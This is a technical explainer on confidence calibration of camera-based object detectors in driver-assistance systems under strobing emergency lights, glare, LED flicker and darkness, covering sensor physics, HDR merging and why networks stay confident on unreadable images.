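# Confidence Calibration of Vision Systems under Strobes, Glare and Darkness

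## What a confidence score is and what it means for it to be calibrated

Software that detects objects in camera images gives each detection a confidence score between 0 and 1, which other software treats as the chance that the detection is correct. The scores are calibrated when they match the share of detections that turn out to be correct. Flashing lights, glare and darkness can make the scores poorly calibrated, which may affect a vehicle's braking on the road.

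Suppose a police car is parked in a traffic lane at night with its roof lights flashing. Another car approaches using a driver-assistance system, software that steers, brakes or warns while a human driver remains responsible, and the driver is not watching the road. The camera captures about thirty images a second. An object detector, a model that outputs boxes around objects, each with a class and a confidence score, puts a box around the police car. If the score is above a fixed limit, the detector passes the box to the braking software. Otherwise, it discards the box, and the braking software receives the same input as it would for an empty lane. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) used footage of a car fitted with emergency lights, filmed through the front camera of a Tesla. One common detector scored the car 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in a frame with them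 on. The researchers had no access to Tesla's own detector, so the figures show what can happen to a score but do not explain any particular crash.

### From raw outputs to a score

A neural network's raw outputs are not probabilities. The last layer of an image classifier with K classes produces K real numbers, the logits z₁ to z_K, which can have any size and either sign. A function named softmax converts them:

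p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

The class with the largest softmax value becomes the answer, and that value becomes the confidence score. If the logits are 4 for "car", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "background", their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum, 64.7, gives 0.84 for "car", 0.11 for "truck" and 0.04 for "background". Doubling all three logits raises "car" to 0.98 without changing the order of the classes. Softmax ensures that the scores are positive and sum to 1, but it does not guarantee that answers with a score of 0.98 are right 98% of the time.

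Many detectors instead use a sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which converts each class's logit separately, so the values need not sum to 1. YOLOv8, a widely used detector, takes the highest of its 80 class values as a box's score. With a sigmoid, a score of 0.98 corresponds to a logit of about 3.9, and a score of 0.03 to about −3.5.

A detector also differs from a classifier in how many results it returns. A classifier must return an answer with a score for every image, while a detector can return fifty boxes or none. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), a survey of detection under changed conditions, represents a detector's output as a set of triples (box, class, score) whose number varies with the image.

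The detector applies two filters to its boxes before outputting them. Several boxes usually land on the same car, so one filter, non-maximum suppression, ranks them by score and deletes any box that overlaps heavily with a higher-scoring one. This depends on the best-placed box also having the highest score. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) explains that when a badly placed box outscores a good one, the filter deletes the good one and the detector can lose the object altogether.

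The other filter is the detection threshold, the score below which the detector discards a box. An engineer picks this threshold, which *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) calls a "configuration parameter". Raising it reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more objects. There is no standard value. YOLOv8's software defaults to 0.25, while *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) cites work in which the best setting ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 depending on the detector and the dataset.

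### What the number ought to mean

The usual definition of perfect calibration is the one that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, adopted:

P(correct | score = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

A detector is calibrated if 80% of its predictions with a score of 0.8 are right, 30% of those with a score of 0.3, and so on for every other score. Suppose a detector outputs 100 boxes with a score of 0.9 and 100 with a score of 0.6. It is calibrated at those scores if 90 of the first hundred and 60 of the second are right. If only 70 of the boxes at 0.9 are right, it is overconfident at that score by 20 percentage points. The same detector can also be underconfident at 0.6, by 15 percentage points if 75 of those boxes are right.

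Calibration is therefore a property of groups of predictions. As Lane notes, a single box with a score of 0.7 is either right or wrong, so its score is off by 0.3 or 0.7 however good the model is. Nobody can conclude from one frame that the detector is miscalibrated.

A detection is correct if the class is right and the predicted box overlaps the real object sufficiently. The common test is whether the area shared by the predicted box and the box around the real object, divided by the total area they cover together, is at least 0.5. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, while recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) defines calibration against precision rather than recall because objects the detector misses have no confidence score.

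Calibration is useful because it lets other software turn a score into a decision. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) makes the point with a weather forecast: if it rains on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast, a person can decide about an umbrella without knowing any meteorology. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, work out the equivalent for a detection threshold. Let one missed object be as bad as λ false alarms, and let p be the probability that a box holds a real object. Keeping the box costs 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it costs λp. The detector should keep the box whenever 1 − p ≤ λp, which rearranges to

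p ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 1/11, or about 0.09. The default of 0.25 implies that a miss is only three times as bad, which looks low for a police car in the lane. This reasoning holds only if p is calibrated. If boxes with a score of 0.09 hold real objects 17% of the time, the rule discards boxes that it should keep.

Networks are often overconfident before any correction, but not every large network is. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that on a standard set of small images, a five-layer network had an average score close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but had scores well above its accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reported that some newer families of networks were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

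### Calibration is not discrimination

A model that gives every prediction a score of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated. However, its scores can't show which tenth of its predictions is wrong, because right and wrong predictions have the same score. Any threshold would either keep all the predictions, as 0.8 does, or discard them all, as 0.95 does.

This model lacks discrimination, the ability to give correct predictions higher scores than wrong ones. A common measure of discrimination is the error-detection AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. This model's AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level.

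A model can also separate positive and negative cases perfectly but be poorly calibrated. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes a model that scores every positive case slightly above 0.5 and every negative case slightly below it. A threshold at 0.5 classifies every case correctly, but as probabilities the scores are nearly 50 percentage points off. This is easy to correct by stretching the scores toward 0 and 1 while keeping their order. That kind of correction can't help the model that always returns 0.9 distinguish positive cases from negative ones. It leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

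Improving calibration can make it harder to tell correct predictions from wrong ones by their scores. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) found this effect with label smoothing, a training method that discourages extreme outputs. A vision system reported to be "well calibrated at night" may therefore have scores that don't help catch its errors.

### Three ways to fail

When most people talk about overconfidence, they mean a wrong answer with a high score. For example, a detector puts a box on a reflection in a wet road, labels it "car" and scores it 0.95. If this happens often, well under 95% of the boxes scored 0.95 are correct. Guo and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its detection network is unsure. A high score on a wrong answer removes the signal to do so, in addition to causing a false alarm.

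Score collapse, as with the police car at 0.03, is the opposite problem: the score drops even though the object is clearly there and the box may fit it well. If this happens to many real objects, correct predictions accumulate at low scores and the detector is underconfident. A single collapse doesn't show miscalibration, because detectors produce many boxes with scores near zero, most of which contain no object. If 3 in every 100 boxes scored 0.03 contain a real object, that score is calibrated, even if one of those objects is the police car. The failure is then one of discrimination, because the detector gave a real car the same score as a patch of background.

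A missed object is a real object for which no box scores above the threshold, so the detector reports no score for it. Score collapse can cause a miss, and a lower threshold can then recover the object. Sometimes, though, the detector has no box for the object at any threshold. Taylor and colleagues ran a large version of YOLOv8 on driving images with the score floor at only 0.001, and it still missed 11–18% of the objects. Deshmukh and colleagues explain that if the stage of a detector that proposes locations proposes none on the object, improving the stage that scores them cannot recover it.

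Software that acts on a detector's output cannot tell a missed object from an empty road. In the emergency-braking model in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025), the controller chooses no braking, light braking or full braking based on the time to collision and a warning index. It does not brake without a detection. *Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving* (2020) describes a planner that weights an uncertain vehicle by the probability that it exists. This lets the car slow gently when a hard threshold would cause either full braking or none, but the planner can only do this for vehicles already on its list of objects.

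When a detector misses an object, the whole system makes a confident error, even though no score is high. *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (2023) formalizes this by noting that every location a detector disregards can count as having a score of 0. A score of 0 for "car" means complete certainty that there is no car. The zero is arguably a convention, since the network never computed it. *TIDE* (2020), a toolbox for sorting detection errors, tried several scores for missed objects, found that the choice changed the results, and concluded that there was no way to tell what the score should be. This is a problem for a single measure of error, but it matters less for safety, because the braking software behaves as if the probability of an object were zero.

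Ordinary calibration figures do not account for objects the detector misses. For example, on a stretch of road with 100 cars at night, a detector might report 40 boxes, each with a score of 0.9. If 36 of them are right, its calibration is perfect even though it missed 64 cars.

### Why lighting is a shift that vehicles meet every day

Calibration is defined over a particular collection of images, so a model calibrated on one collection is no longer guaranteed to be calibrated on another. Distribution shift is a difference between the images engineers used to train or calibrate a model and those it receives in use. It is called covariate shift when the images change but the right answer for a given image does not. Deshmukh and colleagues list illumination, weather and sensor type among the causes of covariate shift. They write that detectors may become overconfident or underconfident under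 shift, and that the direction can differ between classes, object sizes and regions of the image.

Even when the calibration set includes night images, a detector can be calibrated on average but overconfident at night. If 1,000 boxes have a score of 0.8, 900 of them might come from daytime images and 100 from night images. If 738 of the daytime boxes and 62 of the night boxes are correct, the overall accuracy is 80%, which matches the score exactly, but the accuracy at night is only 62%.

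The lighting around a vehicle usually changes far more often than its city or camera. It changes every evening, at every tunnel entrance and with each oncoming pair of headlights, and under a flashing light it changes several times a second. Some of these conditions are rare even in large collections. Feldman and colleagues counted about 27,500 night images in BDD100K, a standard set of 100,000 driving images, but found no night scenes with emergency lights switched on. A detector can therefore be trained on many night images without any examples of a police car with its lights flashing.

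A fixed threshold does not adjust to changes in light. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) tests a camera check that must confirm an obstacle before the car brakes. The check seems to compute its score from edges in the image rather than from a network's confidence, but it still compares that score with a fixed threshold. About 77% of its confirmations were correct by day but only 27% in the evening, because street lamps and reflective surfaces added edges. There were only 92 evening cases, and the share of real obstacles among them may have differed from the daytime share, so the light may not explain the whole drop.

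The same problem can make a neural detector miss objects. Taylor and colleagues set YOLOv8's threshold on clear daytime images so that it would miss at most 20% of objects, but at night it missed 28–36%. Separate thresholds for each night condition brought the misses back to 20%, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

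## What strobes, glare and darkness do to the image

A detection threshold chosen in daylight can fail at night partly because the image has changed. A lens, a sensor and several stages of processing turn light into the numbers the detector receives, and bad lighting can remove detail at each stage.

### From photons to pixel values

Each pixel of a sensor stores electric charge. During the exposure, the time in which the sensor collects light, photons landing on the pixel free electrons, and the pixel keeps them up to a maximum, its full-well capacity. The sensor then amplifies the charge by a factor, the gain, and converts the result to a whole number. If light frees R electrons per millisecond and the exposure lasts t milliseconds, then

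S = min(R × t, W)

D = round(g × (S + noise))

S is the stored charge in electrons, W is the full-well capacity, g is the gain and D is the pixel's value. Once R × t exceeds W, the pixel is saturated and more light does not change D.

The noise has two main sources. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects S electrons on average varies by about √S from one frame to the next. The electronics add read noise of about r electrons at every light level. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

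SNR = S / √(S + r²)

A sensor with a full-well capacity of 10,000 electrons and a read noise of 3 electrons has an SNR of 95 when daylight from a patch of road frees 9,000 electrons in a pixel. In *ISETHDR*, a simulation of car cameras, Liu, Shah and Wandell (2024) estimate that a small pixel collects only a few dozen photons from large parts of a night scene in a 16 ms exposure. At 40 electrons, the sensor's SNR falls to 5.7. Eliminating read noise would only raise it to 6.3, because the rest of the noise comes from the light itself.

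The last column of this table is for a dark car on that road, with paint that returns 20% less light than the asphalt. It gives the difference between one road pixel and one car pixel, divided by the noise in that difference, √(S₁ + S₂ + 2r²).

| Lighting | Electrons freed (road / car) | Electrons stored (road / car) | Difference ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 9,000 / 7,200 | 9,000 / 7,200 | 14 |
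| Night | 40 / 32 | 40 / 32 | 0.84 |
| Deep shadow | 5 / 4 | 5 / 4 | 0.19 |
| Glare | 40,000 / 32,000 | 10,000 / 10,000 | 0 |

At night, the difference in brightness between the car and the road is smaller than the noise. Software can average neighbouring pixels, which improves the signal-to-noise ratio by the square root of the number of pixels averaged. Making the difference five times the noise takes about 35 pixels at the night level and 675 in deep shadow, a block 26 pixels on a side. A distant car may cover no more than that, in which case averaging would erase its outline. Under glare, averaging doesn't help because the car and the road have the same pixel value. A network trained to restore images can fill the area with a plausible surface, but that surface comes from its training images, not from the scene.

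Raising the gain makes a dark image brighter but no clearer, because it multiplies the noise along with the signal. Digitisation adds a smaller loss. A converter with 4,096 levels spread over 10,000 electrons has steps of 2.4 electrons, and the two deep-shadow patches differ by less than one step. An image processor then reconstructs the colours, smooths the noise and compresses the range of brightness (tone mapping). The IEEE's P2020 working group on automotive image quality warns in a white paper that a later computer cannot recover the original values after tone mapping (IEEE, 2018).

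No single exposure suits both the brightest and darkest parts of a night scene. Liu and colleagues report that headlamps and street lights can be 100,000 times as bright as nearby dark areas. At that ratio, if the exposure gives the dark road 40 electrons per pixel, the lamp frees 4 million, 400 times what a pixel can hold. Shortening the exposure enough for a pixel to hold the lamp's signal leaves the road with a tenth of an electron. At 20 decibels for each factor of ten, the scene spans 100 decibels, while the example sensor, with a ratio of 10,000 to 3, covers about 70.

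### Flare and the contrast of a dark car

Flare is stray light that the lens scatters or reflects onto parts of the image away from the source. Liu and colleagues describe two ways it arises. Light scatters at the edge of the lens aperture and on dust and scratches, which produces streaks around a lamp. It also bounces between the glass surfaces inside the lens. A modern coating reflects less than 1% of light, and stray light must bounce at least twice to reach the sensor, so a pair of surfaces passes on less than one part in 10,000. If a lamp is 100,000 times as bright as the road, a reflection of one part in 10,000 is still ten times as bright as the road, provided it stays as compact as the lamp.

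Flare adds the same light to an object and to its background, so the difference between them stays the same while the total grows. With b electrons from the road, c from the car and F from flare:

contrast = (b − c) / (b + F)

At night, the road gives a signal of 40 electrons and the car 32, so the contrast without flare is 20%. If flare adds 200 electrons to both, the contrast drops to 8/240, or 3.3%. By day, when the signals are 9,000 and 7,200 electrons, the same flare only lowers the contrast from 20% to 19.6%, which is why a headlamp that hides a car at night has little effect at noon.

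Software can restore the 20% contrast between car and road by estimating the flare and subtracting it, but this doesn't remove the random variation that the extra photons add. Even after the subtraction, the difference between car and road is only 0.36 times the noise, down from 0.84. Software would have to average about 190 pixels, up from 35, to raise the difference to five times the noise.

A longer exposure collects more light from a dark car, but also more flare. Liu and colleagues compared phone photographs and simulated images of a cyclist and a motorcyclist in front of headlights, at exposures from 5 to 40 ms. Both riders became easier to see as the exposure increased, until at 40 ms flare covered a large part of them.

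Flare can also come from outside the lens. The IEEE white paper shows two consecutive frames from a car with a dirty windscreen that is entering a tunnel. In the first, sunlight on the dust almost hides the car ahead. In the second, a few milliseconds later, the tunnel blocks the sun and the car is clearly visible. The paper also describes reflections that form ghost headlights. Tone mapping brightens dark areas and the ghosts in them, so a driver watching a camera display may see two or three pairs of headlights on one car. A detector gets the same image and could give a high score to a ghost headlight where there is no vehicle.

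### Automatic exposure under a flashing light

A camera sets its exposure from frames it has already captured, so any correction comes late, by a delay that varies from camera to camera. Suppose a camera takes 30 frames a second and corrects two frames late, while an emergency light flashes three times a second, on for five frames and off for five. With the light off, light from the road frees 2,000 electrons in a pixel. With it on, the number rises to 16,000, and the pixel saturates for two frames until the camera cuts the exposure to an eighth. When the emergency light goes off again, only 250 electrons are freed in each of the next two frames, and the SNR falls from 45 to 16. Four frames in every ten therefore have the wrong exposure. With a delay of five frames, all of them would, because each phase would get the exposure meant for the other.

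A slower controller that averages over several flashes avoids the swings, but its frames are somewhat too bright when the light is on and somewhat too dark when it is off. IEEE reports that lamps pulsing too fast for people to see can also disturb automatic exposure and make the brightness of the whole image oscillate.

### Lamps that pulse too fast for the eye

Imatest (2020), which makes image-quality tests, separates the two effects by whether a driver should see the light flash, as with emergency lights, or stay constant, as with brake lights and tail lights. Emergency lights flash from one to a few times a second, so a camera records several frames with the light on and several with it off. LED lamps that look constant often pulse too, because their makers control brightness by switching them rapidly and varying the share of time they are on. Most people see steady light above about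 90 pulses a second (90 Hz).

A camera in daylight may need an exposure shorter than the gap between pulses. Take a lamp that is on for 1 ms in every 10 ms and a camera with a 1 ms exposure. The exposure catches some of the pulse if it starts at any time from 1 ms before the lamp comes on until the lamp goes off again. That is 2 ms out of every 10, so the lamp appears in about 20% of randomly timed frames and looks dark in the other 80%. In general the share is

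(pulse length + exposure) / period

up to a maximum of 1. An exposure of 9 ms would always catch something.

Real frames come at regular intervals, so the misses follow a pattern. At 30 frames a second, the example lamp's cycle shifts by a third of a period with each frame, so only three alignments occur. Depending on where the sequence starts, the camera catches the lamp in one frame out of three or never catches it. It never catches the lamp from 40% of starting points, and this lasts as long as the lamp and camera both keep their rates constant. *An analytic-numerical image flicker study to test novel flicker metrics* (Wittpahl, Deegan and colleagues, 2021) describes a different danger. At 30 frames a second, a lamp pulsing at exactly 180 Hz looks steady, but one pulsing at 180.5 Hz seems to blink once every two seconds, close to the rate of a turn signal. IEEE lists misread traffic signals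 and speed signs among the possible results.

Mains-powered lamps caused a milder version of this problem, which engineers solved by matching the exposure to the 50 or 60 Hz of the supply, but LED lamps have no common frequency to match. *What the Flicker Is Going on Here?* (Miller and Irvin, 2024) calls on car makers to use much higher frequencies for people's health and comfort. Cameras would benefit too, although a lamp that is on 10% of the time would have to pulse at about 900 Hz for a 1 ms exposure to always catch it.

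When a pulsing lamp lights the scene, it affects the whole image. Most sensors have a rolling shutter, which starts exposing each row of pixels slightly after the row above. If the example lamp lights a road, about 20% of the rows catch a pulse, so the frame shows bright and dark horizontal bands. These bands can cut across a car and add false edges to it. A global shutter exposes all rows at once, so the whole frame brightens or darkens instead.

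### The cost of catching every pulse

The direct remedy for flicker is a longer exposure, and a camera needs about 11 ms to catch at least one pulse from any lamp at 90 Hz or more. Wittpahl and colleagues simulated a simplified pixel under 24 combinations of lamp and exposure, using measures that P2020 had proposed. The Flicker Modulation Index is 100 × (max − min)/(max + min), where max and min are the lamp's highest and lowest brightness in a video. The Flicker Detection Index is the probability that the lamp stands out from its unlit level by a set margin. For the example lamp and a 1 ms exposure, this probability would be at most about 0.2 over randomly timed frames. Exposures of 11 ms did better than exposures of 5 ms on both indices. A third measure, of how often the lamp keeps its expected brightness, proved faulty because it compared a pulsing lamp with one that is always on.

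An 11 ms exposure in daylight can saturate an ordinary pixel, and it blurs anything moving relative to the camera. Gabriel Bowers, an engineer at the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, calculated the blur at 120 km/h in an interview with AutoSens, which organises conferences on vehicle sensing. The image of a street sign smears across about 3 micrometres of the sensor when the sign is 50 m away and about 7 micrometres when it is 30 m away. Many pixels are 1 to 3 micrometres wide. As the car covers those 20 m, the sign's image becomes 1.7 times as wide but the blur becomes 2.3 times as long, so the sign can become harder to read.

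Sensor makers have dealt with saturation more successfully than with blur. Some sensors split each pixel into a large and a small light detector. In the design that Liu and colleagues simulated, the small detector is 100 times less sensitive. In their simulation of the motorcyclist, flare saturated large areas of the image from the large detectors, but he remained visible in the image from the small ones. The combined image also showed a deer in the dark part of the scene. Other sensors add charge storage to each pixel. Both designs allow long exposures in bright light, but the blur remains. Jamdar (2026), in *ISET-LFM*, calls the conflict between flicker and blur in split-pixel sensors a "fundamental trade-off".

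Combining readings of different sensitivity can also make a brighter patch much noisier than a slightly darker one. Suppose a long exposure fills the pixel at 10,000 electrons, where its SNR is 100. A slightly brighter patch saturates it, so the sensor has to use a reading with a hundredth of the sensitivity, where the signal is about 100 electrons and the SNR is below 10. IEEE describes such drops in SNR at tunnel entrances and exits, in sensors that combine several exposures. In its example, making the drops smaller reduced dynamic range from 144 to 120 decibels.

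IEEE published P2020's work as a formal standard in March 2025 (IEEE, 2025). Bowers lists its seven indicators, which include flare, noise, dynamic range and flicker. All seven describe the camera and its image, so they don't measure a detector's confidence scores under the same lighting, even when the camera does well on every one.

### Merging exposures taken at different moments

Many cameras cover a high dynamic range (HDR) by taking several exposures in quick succession and merging them. *SoK* (2024), a survey of camera security in autonomous vehicles, describes the method as common in automotive sensors and notes that it can distort fast-moving objects. Merging also assumes that the light stays the same between exposures. If the long exposure lasts eight times as long as the short one, and light from a patch of road frees 1,600 electrons in a pixel during the long one, it should free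 200 during the short one. Software can then scale the two readings and combine them. But if a flash falls only within the long exposure and raises its count to 10,000, the scaled reading for the road is about six times as bright as the one from the short exposure. The software has to keep the false reading, drop it or blend the two.

Domeke, Kühr and colleagues aimed pulsed light at seven cameras and compared the video with video under steady light of matched strength (*Lights, Camera, Attack*, preprint, September 2026). On a home security camera, the median brightness fell by 43%, and a third of the frames lost at least 80% of their brightness. On two small camera modules, the median rose by 318% and 351%. On a phone, it rose by 214%, but half of the frames lost at least 80% of their brightness. An indoor camera's overall brightness changed by only 5%, but the contrast between a test target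 and its background, relative to noise, fell by about half.

Pulsed light made the security camera's picture slightly darker than it was with no added light. The picture's median brightness was 11 with no added light, 68 under steady light and 9 under pulsed light. In all ten repeat trials with pulsed light, the camera switched on its own spotlight or infrared lamp as if the scene were dark, which it never did under steady light.

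HDR merging probably does not explain all of the darkening. One of the seven cameras ran without HDR as a control, and its median brightness still fell by 42%. About a quarter of its frames (27%) lost at least half their brightness, but only 1% lost 80% or more, so the most extreme darkening seems to be associated with HDR. Makers keep their processing secret, however, and the researchers could compare only the finished video.

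The researchers also tested OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in a parked car. In 23% of the frames, the area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness, and in the worst frame the cone's contrast with its background, relative to noise, fell by 91%. The median brightness of the whole frame rose by 87%, so a check on average brightness would not have caught this. The areas around a pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter, with glare nearby. OpenPilot's display stopped showing either a planned path or a blocked one. The researchers did not measure detections or confidence scores, so the damage to the image does not establish that a detector missed anything. They aimed the light deliberately, so the results don't show how often the lights of a real emergency vehicle would have the same effect.

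Sensors that record bright and dark areas at the same moment, as split pixels do, avoid the gap between exposures. For cameras with this gap, Domeke and colleagues tested a filter that compares the exposures before merging them and leaves out one that does not fit. In 756 simulated night cases, the filter found the disturbed exposure every time and rejected no clean ones, and the median error in brightness fell from 60% to 13%. The long exposure was the disturbed one in every case, and they acknowledge that an ordinary sudden change of light could also trigger the filter. Leaving out the long exposure removes the best record of the dark areas, so the merged frame can have roughly the right brightness and still show little of an unlit car.

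## Why a network stays confident on an image it cannot read

A frame that shows almost nothing of an unlit car goes through the network like any other frame, and the network returns a score for every class. The top score can be high because softmax only compares the classes with each other. If a bad image lowers every logit by the same amount c, each exponential shrinks by the same factor, and the factor cancels:

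exp(z_k − c) / [exp(z₁ − c) + … + exp(z_K − c)] = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

In the earlier example, softmax gave "car" a score of 0.84 from logits of 4, 2 and 1, and it would give the same score from logits of −6, −8 and −9. A sigmoid scores each logit separately, so a drop in the logit for "car" lowers its score, but an empty road also gets a low score for "car". Neither function has an output for an unreadable image unless engineers add one and train the network to use it.

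### How training enlarges the logits

Engineers usually train a classifier by minimising the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the score of the correct class. With two classes, the loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the correct class's logit minus the other one. When m is 2, the score is 0.88 and the loss is 0.127. When m is 4, they are 0.98 and 0.018, and when m is 8, they are 0.9997 and 0.0003. The loss never reaches zero, so once the network classifies its training images correctly, multiplying all the logits by any number above 1 still reduces the loss.

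The images a network gets wrong during training limit how confident it becomes. If it cannot tell two classes apart in some kind of image, and one of them is correct nine times in ten, the loss is lowest when the network gives that class a score of 0.9. A network trained on many unreadable night images could therefore learn to give them low scores. However, people can only label the objects they can see, so unreadable images tend to be missing from the training set.

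*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reports a result that fits this account. Within one family of networks, those with longer initial training were more accurate but worse calibrated, while the number of images used in that training made no significant difference.

### Scaling an image up without limit

Large logits on training images only partly explain high scores on images unlike them. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that ReLU networks, a very common type, unavoidably give high scores to some inputs far from their training data. A ReLU is a unit that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For almost any input x, a ReLU network's highest softmax score on αx tends to 1 as the factor α grows without limit.

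The proof relies on the network being linear in pieces. Its ReLUs divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the logits are

f(x) = Vx + a

where V is a fixed matrix and a is a fixed vector. Increasing α moves the input along a straight line away from zero. The regions are convex and there are only finitely many, so beyond some point the line stays in one region forever. From there on, the gap between the logits of classes 1 and 2 is

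α(v₁ − v₂)·x + (a₁ − a₂)

where v₁ and v₂ are the rows of V for those classes. This gap grows in proportion to α. If it is 0.5 at α = 1 and the constants are equal, the score of the leading class is 0.62. At α = 10 it is 0.993. The theorem fails only if two classes have identical rows in V, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. Dividing the logits by a fixed number doesn't help, since a larger α makes up for it.

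Hein and colleagues also proved that a softmax network that scores inputs by their distance from training examples gives every class nearly the same score when an input is far from those examples. Softmax is therefore not the only cause of high confidence on unreadable images.

A camera's pixels saturate, so the input to the network cannot grow without limit, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem therefore does not directly apply to images. If the maximum pixel value is 1, an overexposed camera delivers min(αx, 1) instead of αx. As α grows, every pixel that receives any light reaches 1, so the image turns white and the network's score approaches its score for a white image, which could be high or low.

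The researchers tested the bounded case with random noise, on four networks trained to recognise digits or small photographs. After they scaled up the noise and clipped it to the valid range, 98.7% to 99.9% of the images got a score above 0.95. For the network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, the score without clipping typically reached 0.999 when the noise was multiplied by 8.1. Clipping at that factor would leave about 88% of the pixel values at their maximum, so a nearly saturated image can get a very high score. The experiment doesn't show how often glare on a road has this effect, because the images contained no scene and the researchers scaled them in search of high scores.

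Hein and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network to give all classes equal scores on noise, which lowered its average confidence on noise from 0.83 to 0.10. But its average confidence stayed at 0.76 on photographs from a related set with different classes, where none of its answers could be right.

### Scaling an image down to black

Darkness moves the input the other way, and here the bounds on pixel values do not get in the way. Let f include all preprocessing, let 0 stand for a black image, and let x and x′ be two different scenes. Since f is continuous,

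f(αx) → f(0) as α → 0

f(αx) − f(αx′) → f(0) − f(0) = 0

When glare or darkness removes every difference between images, the network returns the same class with the same confidence for every scene. This does not determine whether that confidence is high or low.

As an image darkens towards black, the confidence score can fall and then rise again. Close to black, the logits are αVx + f(0), where the first term depends on the scene and the second is constant. Suppose that in a two-class network in full light, the scene adds 6 to the logit gap in favour of "pedestrian" and the constant adds 2 in favour of "car". Suppose also that the network stays in one linear region from full light to black, which a real network would not do.

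| Brightness α | Gap in favour of "pedestrian" | Answer | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | pedestrian | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 1 | pedestrian | 0.73 |
| 0.33 | 0 | tie | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | −1.1 | car | 0.75 |
| 0 | −2 | car | 0.88 |

A confidence threshold of 0.7 would reject the network's answer when the top class scores are nearly tied, but accept its wrong answer when the scene is darker. If the network labels every black frame "car" with a score of 0.88 and 30% of the scenes contain a car, it is overconfident by 58 percentage points, and its error-detection AUROC is 0.5.

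A real dark frame is also noisy. Once the noise is much larger than the signal, raising the gain brightens the image but still reveals almost nothing of the scene. The network's output then depends on how it responds to noise, which can differ from how it responds to a black image.

### Stored averages and context

Many convolutional networks use batch normalisation, which can make darkness more disruptive. It converts an internal signal h to (h − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the signal's mean and standard deviation over the training images. Suppose μ is 10 and σ is 4, and two patches of a daylight image produce signals of 14 and 6, which become +1 and −1. If the signals shrink in proportion to the light, then at a tenth of the brightness they are 1.4 and 0.6, which become −2.15 and −2.35. The difference between the patches has shrunk from 2 to 0.2, and both values are far lower than usual. Later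 layers then receive a pattern that reflects the stored averages more than the scene, and nothing ensures that they respond to it with low confidence.

A network may also give a high score because cues associated with an object can remain visible when the object is hidden. Relying on any cue that predicts the label lowers the training loss, so a network may learn to associate lane markings or a pair of lamps with cars. If those cues are visible at night, the network can answer "car" without any view of the car. The answer may often be right, but its score then reflects how often such scenes contain cars and gives little information about whether this one does.

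Vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in text, can also rely on the wording of a question. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (Fauzan and Surya, 2026) describes the results of DriveBench, which tested 12 such models on driving questions. The models often answered from general knowledge or cues in the text, especially when the image was degraded or missing.

### Evidence that networks become more cautious

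*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) questions the view that networks are overconfident on unfamiliar images. It reports that predictions usually drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. The constant is close to the best prediction a network could make without looking at the input. For a classifier, that best prediction is each class's share of the training set, so ten equally common classes would each get a score of 0.1.

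The study used eight datasets, seven of images and one of text. It measured how unfamiliar a new set was by training a small classifier to tell that set apart from the training set. The more easily the classifier could do this, the closer the main network's predictions were to the constant.

One explanation is that a trained layer responds strongly to only a few patterns in its input, which unfamiliar images match less well. The signal then shrinks from layer to layer until the network's biases, the constants it adds at each layer, determine most of the output. In the networks tested, the output from the biases alone was close to the best constant prediction. Networks with batch normalisation showed similar trends. The test used rotated digits and noisy photographs but no dark images.

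Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. Images altered to fool a digit classifier produced stronger internal signals, and the predictions moved away from the constant. Adding impulse noise to photographs also moved the predictions of an age-estimation network away from the constant. The network predicted higher ages as the noise increased, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Blur moved the same network's predictions toward the constant, as expected. This difference matters for night images, which often contain both blur and noise.

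The two accounts are compatible because the logits in any region are Vx + a. When an input produces a larger Vx than the training images do, the gaps between logits grow and the score rises, as Hein and colleagues proved for inputs scaled up without limit. When Vx is small, the term a dominates and the prediction settles near a constant. Darkness, blur and a uniform veil of flare all remove detail, so they should usually move the prediction toward that constant. A bright lamp, amplified noise or a reflection shaped like a headlight could instead produce a large Vx and a high score.

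A network can become less confident on unfamiliar images and still be too confident. The CIFAR-10 network that Hein and colleagues trained in the ordinary way had an average confidence of 0.95 on normal test images and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers. House numbers belong to none of the ten classes, so every answer on those photographs was wrong.

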